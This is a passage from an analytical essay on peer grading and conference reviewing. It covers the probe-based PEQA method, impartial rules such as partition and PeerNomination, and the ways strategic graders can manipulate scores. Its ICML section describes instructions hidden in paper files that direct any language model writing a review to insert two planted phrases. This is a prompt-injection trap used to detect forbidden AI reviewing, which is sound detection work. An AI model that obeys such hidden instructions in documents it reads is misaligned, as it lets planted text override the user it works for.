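To find which part of PEQA produced the improvement, the researchers took the marks from the median session, randomly treated two of each student's five papers as probes, and recalculated the scores. Subtracting the estimated biases and then taking the median removed the errors entirely. Weighting the graders by reliability as well, as PEQA does, did no better, so subtracting bias accounted for essentially all of the gain. The students in the median session had received no marks for accurate grading, so the trial gives no evidence that this incentive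 matters. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that supervision had already kept students in both sessions attentive.

### When probes give the wrong correction

PEQA depends on students treating probes like any other paper. To check this, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the hypothesis that students under-graded the other papers more than the probes, and rejected it with a p-value of 0.09. The rejection is weak evidence by the usual 5% standard. The test also combined all three rounds, and in the first two there was hardly any under-grading to compare. The students had never used the system and had little chance to learn to recognise probes.

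In a longer course, students might learn to recognise the probes. Suppose 300 students grade four papers each. PEQA can work with as few as three probes, but then 200 students would grade each probe while only two or three would grade each of the other papers, and students who compared notes would soon identify the probes. Even with 100 probes, the most the design allows, six students would grade each one. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest inventing papers with deliberate mistakes, whose scores staff know without grading them. To give every paper two graders, staff would need 300 invented papers, as many as there are students.

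A strategic student who recognises the probes can use the correction to lower rivals' marks. If the student gives each probe 20 points too many and marks the other papers accurately, staff will estimate a bias of +20 and subtract 20 points from the student's mark for each of those papers. The student will also look perfectly reliable and receive a very large weight. Anyone who inspected the student's original marks for rivals would find them fair.

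A student can also take points off only the strong papers, without recognising any probes. Suppose half of all papers are strong and the student takes 12 points off each of those.

| The student's two probes | Estimated bias | Effect on a strong rival | Effect on a weak paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | −12 | 0 | +12 |
| One of each | −6 | −6 | +6 |
| Both weak | 0 | −12 | 0 |

Leaving out noise, half of the deduction remains in the student's corrected mark on average. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using both strong and weak probes (papers whose scores staff already know) to estimate a separate bias for each kind, an approach nobody has yet tested. This would also correct the marks of honest graders who pull scores towards the middle, without staff having to establish anyone's motive. But estimating reliability separately for each kind as well would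 take at least two probes of each, so students would spend more time grading probes.

If a student takes points off one rival's paper, the probes won't detect it, and the regrade is the only remaining protection. For example, student A, who takes 11 points off every paper, might take another 15 off a rival's paper worth 85.

| A's reported score | Assigned score before any regrade | A's marks if the author asks for a regrade | A's marks if the author does not |
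|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 82.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 58 | 73.7 | −10.8 | +4.7 |

If the author asks, staff restore the 85 and A loses many marks. An honest grader who gave the paper 58 after overlooking a correct step would lose just as many, so the penalty falls equally on deliberate under-grading and honest error. In the trial, marks for accuracy could not fall below zero, which protected honest graders from such losses but also limited the deterrent.

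The last column follows from PEQA's rule for papers that nobody asks to have regraded. Staff treat the assigned score as the true one, so a grader earns marks for moving the score in either direction. A therefore earns more for the lie than for the usual mark. The proof that graders do better by being accurate also assumes that a grader cannot influence how accurate the score would have been without them. That assumption fails here because the grader helped to set the assigned score that stands in for the true one. An organiser could award no marks for grading these papers, but graders would then earn marks only when an author asked for a regrade.

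Much therefore depends on students recognising when their score is too low. Many in a large online course might not bother to ask for a regrade over a few points. If everyone with a low score did ask, staff would have to regrade about half of the papers, because on a 100-point scale noise leaves roughly that many at least slightly below their true scores. In the trial, only 3 of the 42 students in the PEQA session asked, but the questions were worth one or two points and most scores were exactly right.

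Staff make errors too. If staff score a probe 10 points too high, each student who marks it correctly appears 5 points too harsh on average across two probes, and the correction adds 5 points to all of that student's other marks. The student also appears inconsistent and loses weight in the average. With only three probes in the class, one such mistake would distort the marks given by two thirds of the students. An error in a plain spot check affects only the rewards of the people who graded that paper.

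The method suits courses where staff can establish true scores and keep the work anonymous. A research funder has no such scores, so subtracting a reviewer's apparent bias might remove an honest opinion. A department whose members rate each other cannot hide who is being rated, or add an invented colleague to test the raters.

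## Removing the grader's stake in the scores

An organiser without known scores to check against can still use an impartial mechanism, which stops graders from affecting their own results. Graders then gain nothing by marking down a rival, so the organiser need not find out whether a low mark was deliberate, and no grader is penalised for an honest mistake. The organiser can use the group-level test to judge whether manipulation is serious enough to need such a mechanism.

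### Two groups that grade each other

The simplest impartial mechanism is partition, in which the organiser randomly divides people into two groups, has each group grade the other, and awards a fixed number of prizes within each group. For example, if six applicants compete for two grants, one applicant in each group receives a grant.

| Group 1 | True score | Group 2 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
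| a | 82 | d | 80 |
| b | 74 | e | 78 |
| c | 72 | f | 60 |

If everyone marks accurately, *a* and *d* win. If *c* gives *d* a zero, *d*'s average falls from 80 to 53 and *e* wins the grant in Group 2. But *c* still finishes third in Group 1, because only *d*, *e* and *f* mark *c*'s work. The marks *c* gives can only change who wins the Group 2 grant, which *c* is not competing for.

This works only if each group has its own prizes. If the grants went to the two highest averages overall, *c* could give zeros to everyone in Group 2 and climb from fifth place to third.

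The drawback is that good candidates may land in the same group. If the draw had put *a*, *d* and *f* together, *d* would have lost to *a*, while *e* would have won the other grant with a lower score than *d*. Comparing *d* with *e* would be unreliable, since nobody marks both and one group may be stricter than the other. Acting on the comparison would also give graders a stake in the scores again. The table shows the average share of deserving winners who miss out because of the grouping alone, assuming all marks are perfectly accurate.

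| People | Prizes | Deserving winners who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 24% |
| 20 | 4 | 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3% |

Partition therefore suits a large funder better than a small department. Olckers and Walsh describe a remedy by Aziz and colleagues, who use more than two groups and base each group's number of prizes on the marks it receives from outside. Suppose each grader shares 100 points among people in other groups, and each group's share of the prizes matches its share of the points. Graders cannot change their own group's share, because all their points go to other groups. With two equal groups, this would achieve nothing because each would always receive half the points.

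### What no impartial rule can promise

An impartial rule, under which nobody's nomination affects whether they themselves win, has unavoidable drawbacks. Suppose each person nominates one other person, and the organiser must award exactly one prize by a fixed rule that leaves nothing to chance. The economists Holzman and Moulin proved in 2013 that no impartial rule can meet two modest requirements together, that a person nominated by everybody else always wins and that a person with no nominations never does.

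The problem arises with just three people. Suppose *a* nominates *b*, *b* nominates *c* and *c* nominates *a*, and the rule gives the prize to *a*. If *a* had nominated *c* instead, *c* would have had both of the others' nominations and would have had to win. So whether *a* wins depends on *a*'s own nomination. The same argument works if the rule picks *b* or *c*.

An organiser can get around this problem by relaxing one of the conditions. One option is to give the prize to anyone with more than half of the nominations and otherwise to nobody. Another is to draw one nomination at random, although someone with a single nomination may then win.

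Rules that use chance can do better than a single draw. Researchers judge them by the average number of nominations the winner receives, as a fraction of the number the most popular person receives. Partitioning people into two groups guarantees only a quarter, because on average half of the nominations cross between the groups and a coin toss decides which group's winner gets the prize. The best possible guarantee is a half, achieved by a rule that considers people one by one in a random order, keeps a provisional winner, and counts nominations only from people who are already out of the running.

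*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) shows that an outsider's guess about who will win can improve the selection. If each person makes one nomination, the organiser can consider the predicted winner last, when nearly all the nominations count. The person selected then has the most nominations if the prediction was right, and on average at least half the highest number if it was wrong. An instructor's rough impression of a class might serve as the prediction. However, the guarantees concern the number of nominations, and popular candidates are not always the best.

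### Lost expertise and lost effort

Partition also stops some of the best-qualified people from judging a piece of work. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss with similarity scores, which estimate how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper. Suppose *a* is the only expert on *b*'s work, *b* on *c*'s and *c* on *a*'s. Any division into two groups puts at least two of them in the same group, where they cannot grade each other, so at least one of the three works loses its expert. When each work receives one review, no method of dividing people can guarantee keeping more than two thirds of the total similarity.

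Real conferences have more than one expert on most topics. Dhull and colleagues used data from the 2018 ICLR conference, first treating each paper as if it had a single author. A random split lost less than 20% of the total similarity, and the best algorithm lost less than 1% with one review per paper. With the real authors, the random split lost 16.8% and the algorithm lost 11.7%, because co-authors have to be in the same group, which leaves fewer ways to divide people. Leaving out the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers cut the algorithm's loss to 8.9%.

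With one author per paper and three reviews each, seven groups would be enough to avoid any loss of expertise. But the organiser would then have to choose winners separately within each smaller group, which makes the results less reliable. The similarity scores only predict expertise, so these figures do not measure how much accuracy the decisions lose.

Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues measured accuracy directly in *HirePeer* (2020). They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, write advice for newcomers. Fifty workers in each version of the experiment then compared 50 pairs of each other's pieces, and those who wrote the ten highest-ranked pieces earned bonuses of up to $10. People with no stake judged the same kind of pairs to provide a standard.

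The ranking from an ordinary rule scored 96.6% for agreement with that standard, and the ranking from the best of three impartial rules scored 88.8%. The impartial rule ignores about three quarters of the comparisons, because it can use a comparison only if both pieces come from one group and the grader belongs to the other. Kotturi and colleagues think workers under this rule probably also tried less, though they did not measure effort directly. Those workers gave a median rating of 2 out of 7 to the idea that their effort affected their final rank, compared with 4 under the ordinary rule. The experiment changed the rule and the instructions together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

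In this case, the impartial rule seems to have done more harm than the cheating it prevented would have, because the ordinary ranking was accurate even with bonuses at stake.

An impartial rule also has little effect on graders who do not know about it. In another experiment by Kotturi and colleagues, 170 workers earned a bonus if a product review they had edited ranked highly. The review belonged in sixth place, but workers who knew nothing about the rule ranked it 4.3 on average. Those who learned that their ranking could not affect their own item ranked it 5.5, while a warning that the rule existed to prevent cheating made almost no difference. The experiment measured self-praise, not under-grading, but it suggests that organisers should explain to graders that their rankings cannot affect their own results. However, this explanation may also make graders think there is no point in making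 an effort.

### A prize for everyone with enough nominations

An organiser who can let the number of winners vary does not have to set separate prizes for each group. Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2023), in *PeerNomination*, propose a rule for choosing about *k* winners from *n* people, each of whom ranks *m* others:

1. The organiser calculates a quota of *m* × *k* / *n* nominations per grader.
2. The works at the top of each grader's list receive nominations until the quota runs out. If a fraction remains, the next work receives a nomination with that probability.
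3. A work wins if at least half of its graders nominate it.

With 120 people, 25 prizes and nine works per grader, each grader has a quota of 1.875 nominations. The grader nominates the first work on their list and, 87.5% of the time, the second. A work needs five nominations out of nine to win.

A grader can still withhold a nomination from a rival, but any prize the rival loses does not go to anyone else. Graders' reports don't affect their own totals, and the organiser never compares one total with another. Honest harshness doesn't matter either, because strict graders have the same quota as generous ones.

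The organiser gives up control over the number of prizes. Suppose three people rank each other for one prize, and each comes first on one list and second on the other. The quota is two thirds, so each person independently has a two-thirds chance of winning. The chance that nobody wins is 4%, and the chance that everybody wins is 30%. In larger groups with accurate graders, the number of winners stays close to the target, and Lev and colleagues adjust the quota slightly to bring it closer. But if all the graders in the 120-person example ranked at random, only about three works, instead of 25, would get the five nominations needed to win.

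### Giving unreliable graders less influence

The weighted version of PeerNomination reduces this problem by counting some graders' nominations less than others'. It has no probe papers from which to estimate reliability, as PEQA does, so it uses agreement with the other people who graded the same works. The most effective version gives each grader a weight of

(1 − d)^γ,

where *d* is the grader's average disagreement with the nominations that those works received, and γ controls how severely the rule treats disagreement. If *d* is 0.3, the weight is 0.7 when γ is 1 and 0.49 when γ is 2. A work wins if the graders who nominate it hold at least half of the total weight of its graders.

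Suppose two graders with weights of 0.9 each nominate a work, and three with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 do not. The nominations carry 1.8 of the total weight of 3.3, so the work wins although most of its graders did not nominate it.

Weights can give graders a new reason to cheat. Suppose *a* grades both *b* and *c*, and *b* also grades *c*. If *b* expects a poor review from *a*, *b* can contradict *a* about *c*, which lowers *a*'s weight and makes the poor review count for less. Lev and colleagues prevent this in two ways. A grader's weight depends only on reviews of the works that the grader also reviewed, so the effect of a lie cannot spread through the whole group as it could under PeerRank. The organiser also splits people into two halves that grade each other. Anyone who grades *b* is then in the other half and grades different works from *b*, so *b* can never affect that person's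 weight. The halves do not have separate prizes, as they would in ordinary partition, so it does not matter if most of the best candidates are in one half.

A grader rated inaccurate loses influence but no marks or money, and no one accuses the grader of anything. A false alarm therefore harms the grader much less than a mistaken fine would. It can still harm the person being graded, because the grader who loses influence may be the only one who judged the work correctly.

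Lev and colleagues simulated 120 people, 25 prizes and nine works per grader. Some graders were accurate, while the rest either ranked at random or tended to reverse the true order. The researchers measured recall, the share of the 25 best candidates who win.

- When every grader was accurate, weighting lowered recall by about 4%, because it penalised harmless disagreements.
- When only a fifth of graders were accurate and the rest ranked at random, recall was 2.28 times as high with weights as without. Part of the reason is that the unweighted rule chose far too few winners.
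- When 40% of graders tended to reverse the order, recall was 34% higher than under a leading partition rule that chose the same number of winners.
- When half of graders tended to reverse the order, recall was close to 50%. With more than half, weighting cannot help, since the wrong opinion becomes the consensus.

Most of the simulations used four groups, which does not always rule out the trick with *a*, *b* and *c*. Lev and colleagues repeated one set with the safe arrangement and found that PeerNomination did slightly better, if anything.

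The simulated graders reported what they believed, and the accurate ones were easy to identify because they made few mistakes. Reviewers at the ALMA observatory seem to put only about two thirds of pairs in the right order. If nearly everyone is moderately unreliable, agreement will be a weaker guide to who deserves more weight.

### Graders with nothing to gain

Impartiality removes a selfish grader's reason to lie but doesn't give them a reason to be honest. As Olckers and Walsh point out, a grader who cares only about winning is indifferent between a truthful report and any other. If reading a paper takes any effort, this grader does best not to read it. Every grader could then submit an arbitrary ranking, and none would gain by being the first to grade honestly.

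If the organiser combines an impartial rule with spot checks, the checks cost honest graders much less. In the earlier calculation, each point off a rival's work was worth $1 to the grader, and keeping deductions to 5 points cost an honest grader $10 per paper. If partition leaves only a mild dislike worth 5 cents a point, the same limit costs 50 cents. A grader with no such dislike does best to report truthfully under any penalty, provided the reward also covers the effort of reading. But the checks need known scores for at least some of the work.

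Dislike may be more than mild, since students in the envelope experiment marked rivals down even when they had nothing to gain. Partition might reduce this hostility, because graders no longer compete for the same prize as the people they mark. I know of no experiment that has tested this.

Friendship causes a similar problem. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) analyses a contest with one prize, in which everyone except the organiser knows who deserves it. Each person most wants to win, and otherwise prefers a friend to a neutral person and a neutral person to an enemy, regardless of who deserves the prize.

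If the organiser knows who is friends or enemies with whom, they can judge each person only on reports from people who are neutral towards them. No report can then help a friend or hurt an enemy, and a deserving person always wins if every two people have a neutral acquaintance in common. Bloch and colleagues prove that if the organiser does not know these relationships and there are at least four people, no rule can both make honesty everyone's best choice and always pick a deserving person when there is one.

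One fallback is to draw a person at random and let them choose the winner from the others. In a simple model, they choose a friend, and a deserving friend if they have one. If 30% of people are deserving and everybody has two friends, the winner is deserving 51% of the time, compared with 30% in a lottery. The model probably overstates favouritism, since many graders would hesitate to put an undeserving friend ahead of a deserving stranger. It also assumes that nobody makes mistakes about who is deserving.

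People can also trade favours. Under partition, two people in the same group cannot help each other, but two in different groups can agree to give each other top marks, and both gain from the deal even though neither could gain by lying alone. Alon and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of prizes, no rule can both resist this kind of cooperation and reliably choose good winners.

An organiser can still make deals harder to arrange. If 120 people are split into two halves and each grades nine random people from the other half, two friends in opposite halves have about a 2% chance of grading each other. In a department of six, where everyone grades the whole of the other half, they would always grade each other. The safe arrangement for PeerNomination never has two people grade each other, so without weights a deal needs a ring of at least four people.

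Weighting graders gives two friends in opposite halves back a little influence. One can lower the weight of the other's harshest critic by grading some of the same works and contradicting the critic on them. With nine works per grader and γ equal to 1, changing one nomination moves the critic's weight by only about 0.01, so the friend would have to share several works with the critic to have much effect.

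## What organisers punish in practice

Since 2025, several large artificial intelligence conferences have rejected papers because one of the authors failed in their duties as a reviewer. Organisers can use this penalty because many reviewers also submit papers to the same conference. The offences are mostly missing reviews, empty reviews and forbidden use of language models, and do not include scoring a competitor's paper too low. Wang and colleagues argue that organisers can hardly tell a strategic review from ordinary disagreement when reviewers judge by criteria with no checkable answer.

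### Missing and empty reviews

In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, began penalising reviewers for "highly irresponsible" reviews. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, can flag such a review, and the program chairs, who run the conference, then decide whether to reject the reviewer's own papers. CVPR also required authors to review that year, because in 2024 it had about 9,000 reviewers for more than 30,000 authors. Its examples of irresponsible reviews were one-sentence reviews, reviews written by a language model, and reviews that miss a substantial part of the paper. It told area chairs not to flag reviewers who had merely misunderstood something or held a different opinion. In 2026, CVPR kept that exemption and added a penalty for missing the deadline.

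NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, began with milder penalties. In *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explain that authors who owe reviews cannot see the reviews of their own papers. At worst, they and their co-authors lose the first five days of the reply period. A reviewer who submits a poor review gets a chance to fix it, and the chairs reject that reviewer's papers only if serious problems remain. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) calls the pilot successful but doesn't give the number of papers rejected. It also extends the scheme to area chairs.

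Figures exist for three other cases. The table combines counts from ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), EMNLP (2025), the reviewing forum CSPaper, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). EMNLP is a conference on natural language processing, and ICML is a conference on machine learning.

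| Conference | What the reviewers had done | Reviewers penalised | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Abandoned their reviews or wrote extremely poor ones | Not published | 19 that would otherwise have been accepted |
| EMNLP 2025 | Submitted none of at least three reviews and gave no notice | 69 of 13,048 | 82 of 8,174 |
| ICML 2026 | Used a language model after agreeing not to | 398 | 497, about 2% of submissions |

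EMNLP announced that it would penalise extremely terse or unprofessional reviews as well as missing ones, but in the policy's first year it punished only people who ignored several reminders and submitted nothing. An honest reviewer would hardly ever do this by accident, so the chairs could attach a heavy penalty to it, much as in Mirrlees's argument for lenient standards and harsh punishments. A reviewer who sent in one careless review out of three was not punished, though EMNLP said it would extend the penalty to such people in later cycles.

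The penalty at EMNLP also fell on co-authors who had met their own obligations. After the decisions, some authors asked to remove the offending colleague from the author list so that the paper could go ahead. The program chairs seriously considered this, but they and the ethics committee of the conference's parent association decided that it would break the association's authorship rules. The chairs also conceded that their earlier warnings could have been clearer.

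Fining a whole class for one student's cheating does little to deter anyone, but co-authors are better able than classmates to intervene because they know who the reviewer is and can call them. CVPR now warns the co-authors of late reviewers that their paper is at risk.

Linking reviewing duties to authorship also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or lend their names to work they had no part in. ICLR admits this about its rule for the 2027 conference, which allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review.

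### Catching a forbidden tool

ICML let reviewers state a preference between a ban on language models and a more permissive rule. It applied the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. For each paper, the organisers then drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. In the paper's file they hid, from human readers, an instruction telling any language model to put both phrases in its review.

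The chance of drawing a particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest review would almost never contain both phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review. ICML needed only a single review, whereas the organiser in the earlier worked example, who accepted a 5% chance of accusing one innocent person among 200 graders, needed about 75 papers from each grader.

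Agarwal and colleagues needed to establish only that a reviewer had used a language model, and some reviewers wrote to admit it. They state that they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The method still misses many offenders. In tests, most language models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the text. The technique was also public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders. The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. 108 of those people were not the designated reviewer for any paper still in the competition, so no paper lost its place because of them.

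ICLR allowed language models if reviewers disclosed them, so it had no such clear rule. ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could lose their own papers. It asked authors who complained about such reviews to supply evidence, which is sensible given how often students resent a low mark. ICLR (2026) reports that it ran two detection programs on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs treated this as one sign of quality among others. For low-quality reviewing, it describes removing reviewers from the pool after repeated flags.

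ICLR was much harsher with authors whose papers cited publications that did not exist. It rejected every paper with a confirmed case, after at least three people had looked at it. Its software often made mistakes, for instance when authors translated a foreign title into English, but a person can usually check whether a publication exists. There is no similar way to check a reviewer's opinion that a result is unimportant.

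In 2026 NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews, which drew complaints. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objects to a trap that "presumes bad faith". Auer marked a paper for rejection because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and withdrew the flag after finding a similar one in a second paper. His mistake could have hurt an innocent author. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to hold them against a paper. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reports overwhelming support for the method among researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

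### When there is evidence of intent

Conferences punish deliberate manipulation when they have evidence of it besides the scores. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a fault in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset all scores to their pre-discussion values, appointed new area chairs and investigated every reported case. They banned the offenders who belonged to the conference's community and rejected their papers.

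NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) lists heavier penalties for collusion. Colluders lose all their papers under consideration, and the chairs may tell the colluders' employers and other conferences. The chairs consider responses from the accused, but time is short and the decision is final.

An offer or a threat involves at least two people and usually leaves a message behind, but a reviewer can mark down a rival alone, without messaging anyone.

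The leak also shows the risk of another possible remedy, making reviewers answer for their scores by name. CVPR planned in 2025 to show reviewers' names to the paper's other reviewers after the decision, but dropped the idea for fear that authors would find out who had reviewed their rejected papers. The 2026 guidelines bring it back. Naming reviewers might deter a strategic reviewer from writing an unfair review, but it might also deter an honest one from harshly criticising a powerful colleague's work.

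### Applicants who review each other

Organisers of distributed peer review also punish reviewers who do not submit their assessments. The ALMA observatory, for example, rejects the proposals of teams that send no rankings. The threat seems to work, since ALMA received all but 19 of the 15,950 reviews due in 2025. However, a team that submits a dishonest ranking on time still meets the requirement.

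ALMA's main protection against such a ranking is the number of other reviewers. Each proposal receives about ten rankings. If the observatory simply averages them, a reviewer who moves the best proposal in the pile from first to last worsens its average position by 0.9 places. Luck alone would typically move the average by about the same amount if honest reviewers ranked almost at random, since a random place among ten has a standard deviation of 2.9 and averaging ten of them divides this by √10. The low agreement between ALMA's reviewers suggests that the actual effect of luck is not much smaller. The most damaging false ranking one reviewer can give therefore does about as much harm as ordinary bad luck, and the reviewer gains little from hurting one competitor among hundreds.

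Adding reviewers also limits the effect of a dishonest score. Going from three to nine, as in the British grant trial, cuts that score's weight from a third to a ninth. This protects small funding calls less, because each rival matters more to the person reviewing them.

Checks on motive have revealed little. ALMA's inquiry into four suspected reversed rankings did not establish the reviewers' reasons, and the Volkswagen Foundation's trial was inconclusive.

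### What written reasons can catch

Conference reviewers have to explain their scores, which gives organisers something more to check. CVPR's guidelines forbid reviewers to say that work has been done before or is well known without citing specific publications and explaining how closely they are related.

Olckers and Walsh describe a model by Baumann (2023) in which evidence requirements expose sloppy claims and also limit how far reports can stray from the truth. Employees compete for a promotion and report on themselves and on colleagues they know. The best employee can make a stronger claim than anyone else, and the harshest review that the evidence permits of that employee is still better than the harshest it permits of the others.

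Suppose *a*'s work is worth 85 and *b*'s 78, and evidence keeps every claim within 10 points of the truth. The organiser adds each person's claim about their own work to the other's report on it.

| | Total for *a* | Total for *b* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 85 + 85 = 170 | 78 + 78 = 156 | *a* |
| Both exaggerate by 10 | 95 + 75 = 170 | 88 + 68 = 156 | *a* |
| Only *b* exaggerates | 85 + 75 = 160 | 88 + 78 = 166 | *b* |

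If both lie as much as they can, the lies cancel and the better person wins, and the organiser doesn't have to find out who lied. If only *b* lies, *a* loses the promotion by being honest. Tighter evidence would prevent this. If it held claims to within 3 points of the truth, *a* would beat a lying *b* by 167 to 159. In general, a lone liar can overtake a rival under this rule only if the gap between them is smaller than the distortion the evidence allows.

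So the value of requiring evidence depends on how much the evidence limits what a reviewer can claim. In the envelope experiment, it limited the count much more than the quality rating, and the students mostly lied about quality. The paper can disprove a reviewer's false claim that an experiment is missing, but not a claim that the contribution is too small for the conference, and that kind of judgement decides close cases.

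Suppose a reviewer honestly thinks a paper with three weaknesses deserves a 6. If its author is a rival, the reviewer can list the same weaknesses, call them serious and give a 4, and every factual statement in the review will still be true. A reviewer who must cite earlier work can cite a real paper and overstate the resemblance. Evidence requirements therefore catch clumsy cheats and careless reviewers who meant no harm, but an expert with a grudge can easily meet them.

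Automatic measures of review quality have the same limit. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, score reviews on how much they contain, how easily authors can act on them, and how closely they tie their comments to the paper. These qualities are useful, but a detailed hostile review could have all of them.

Reviewers' reasons are more helpful when someone uses them to decide how much a review should count. At NeurIPS in 2026, area chairs tell authors early which of the reviewers' concerns they must answer, and may set aside others, such as a complaint about novelty that rests on an unrelated method. This lets them discount an unfair objection without accusing the reviewer. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that a second person check an influential criticism before it affects the decision. Both approaches depend on the person judging the criticism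 having enough time and expertise. Area chairs may also have their own papers in the competition, whereas CVPR's program chairs may not submit any.

### Whether these sanctions miss the harm that matters

The argument for punishing conduct is that honest people can be sure of complying. Reviewers know whether they have submitted their reviews, but a strict reviewer may not know how strict they are. The sanctions also address real harm. Careless marks do the most harm to the best work, and an author who receives an empty review may not care whether the reviewer was lazy or hostile.

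The case against this approach is that the people most able to do damage are the least likely to break the rules. Someone who intends to sink a rival's paper has good reason to submit a long, polite review before the deadline. CVPR's exemption for differences of opinion protects this reviewer as well as the honest dissenter. A low review matters a great deal if its author stands by it. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers in ICLR's records for 2023 to 2025 that had one review well below the rest. The conference accepted 53% of those whose low score later rose and 19% of those whose low score did not. Some of the difference must come from authors who answered the criticism well, and it is impossible to tell from the records how many reviewers kept their scores low because the author was a competitor.

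Sanctions may also make honest criticism riskier. A reviewer who criticises a paper has to make more checkable statements than one who praises it, and so is more likely to make a factual error. CVPR requires references for claims that work is not new, while a favourable reviewer need only summarise what is interesting. A cautious reviewer might respond by being generous, as with a fine for low marks.

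CVPR also plans to give the organisers of later conferences statistics on each reviewer's quality and punctuality. If these records included scores, they could eventually provide the dozens of marks per person needed to test individual reviewers. Organisers could then see who is habitually strict, but would still have to find out why.
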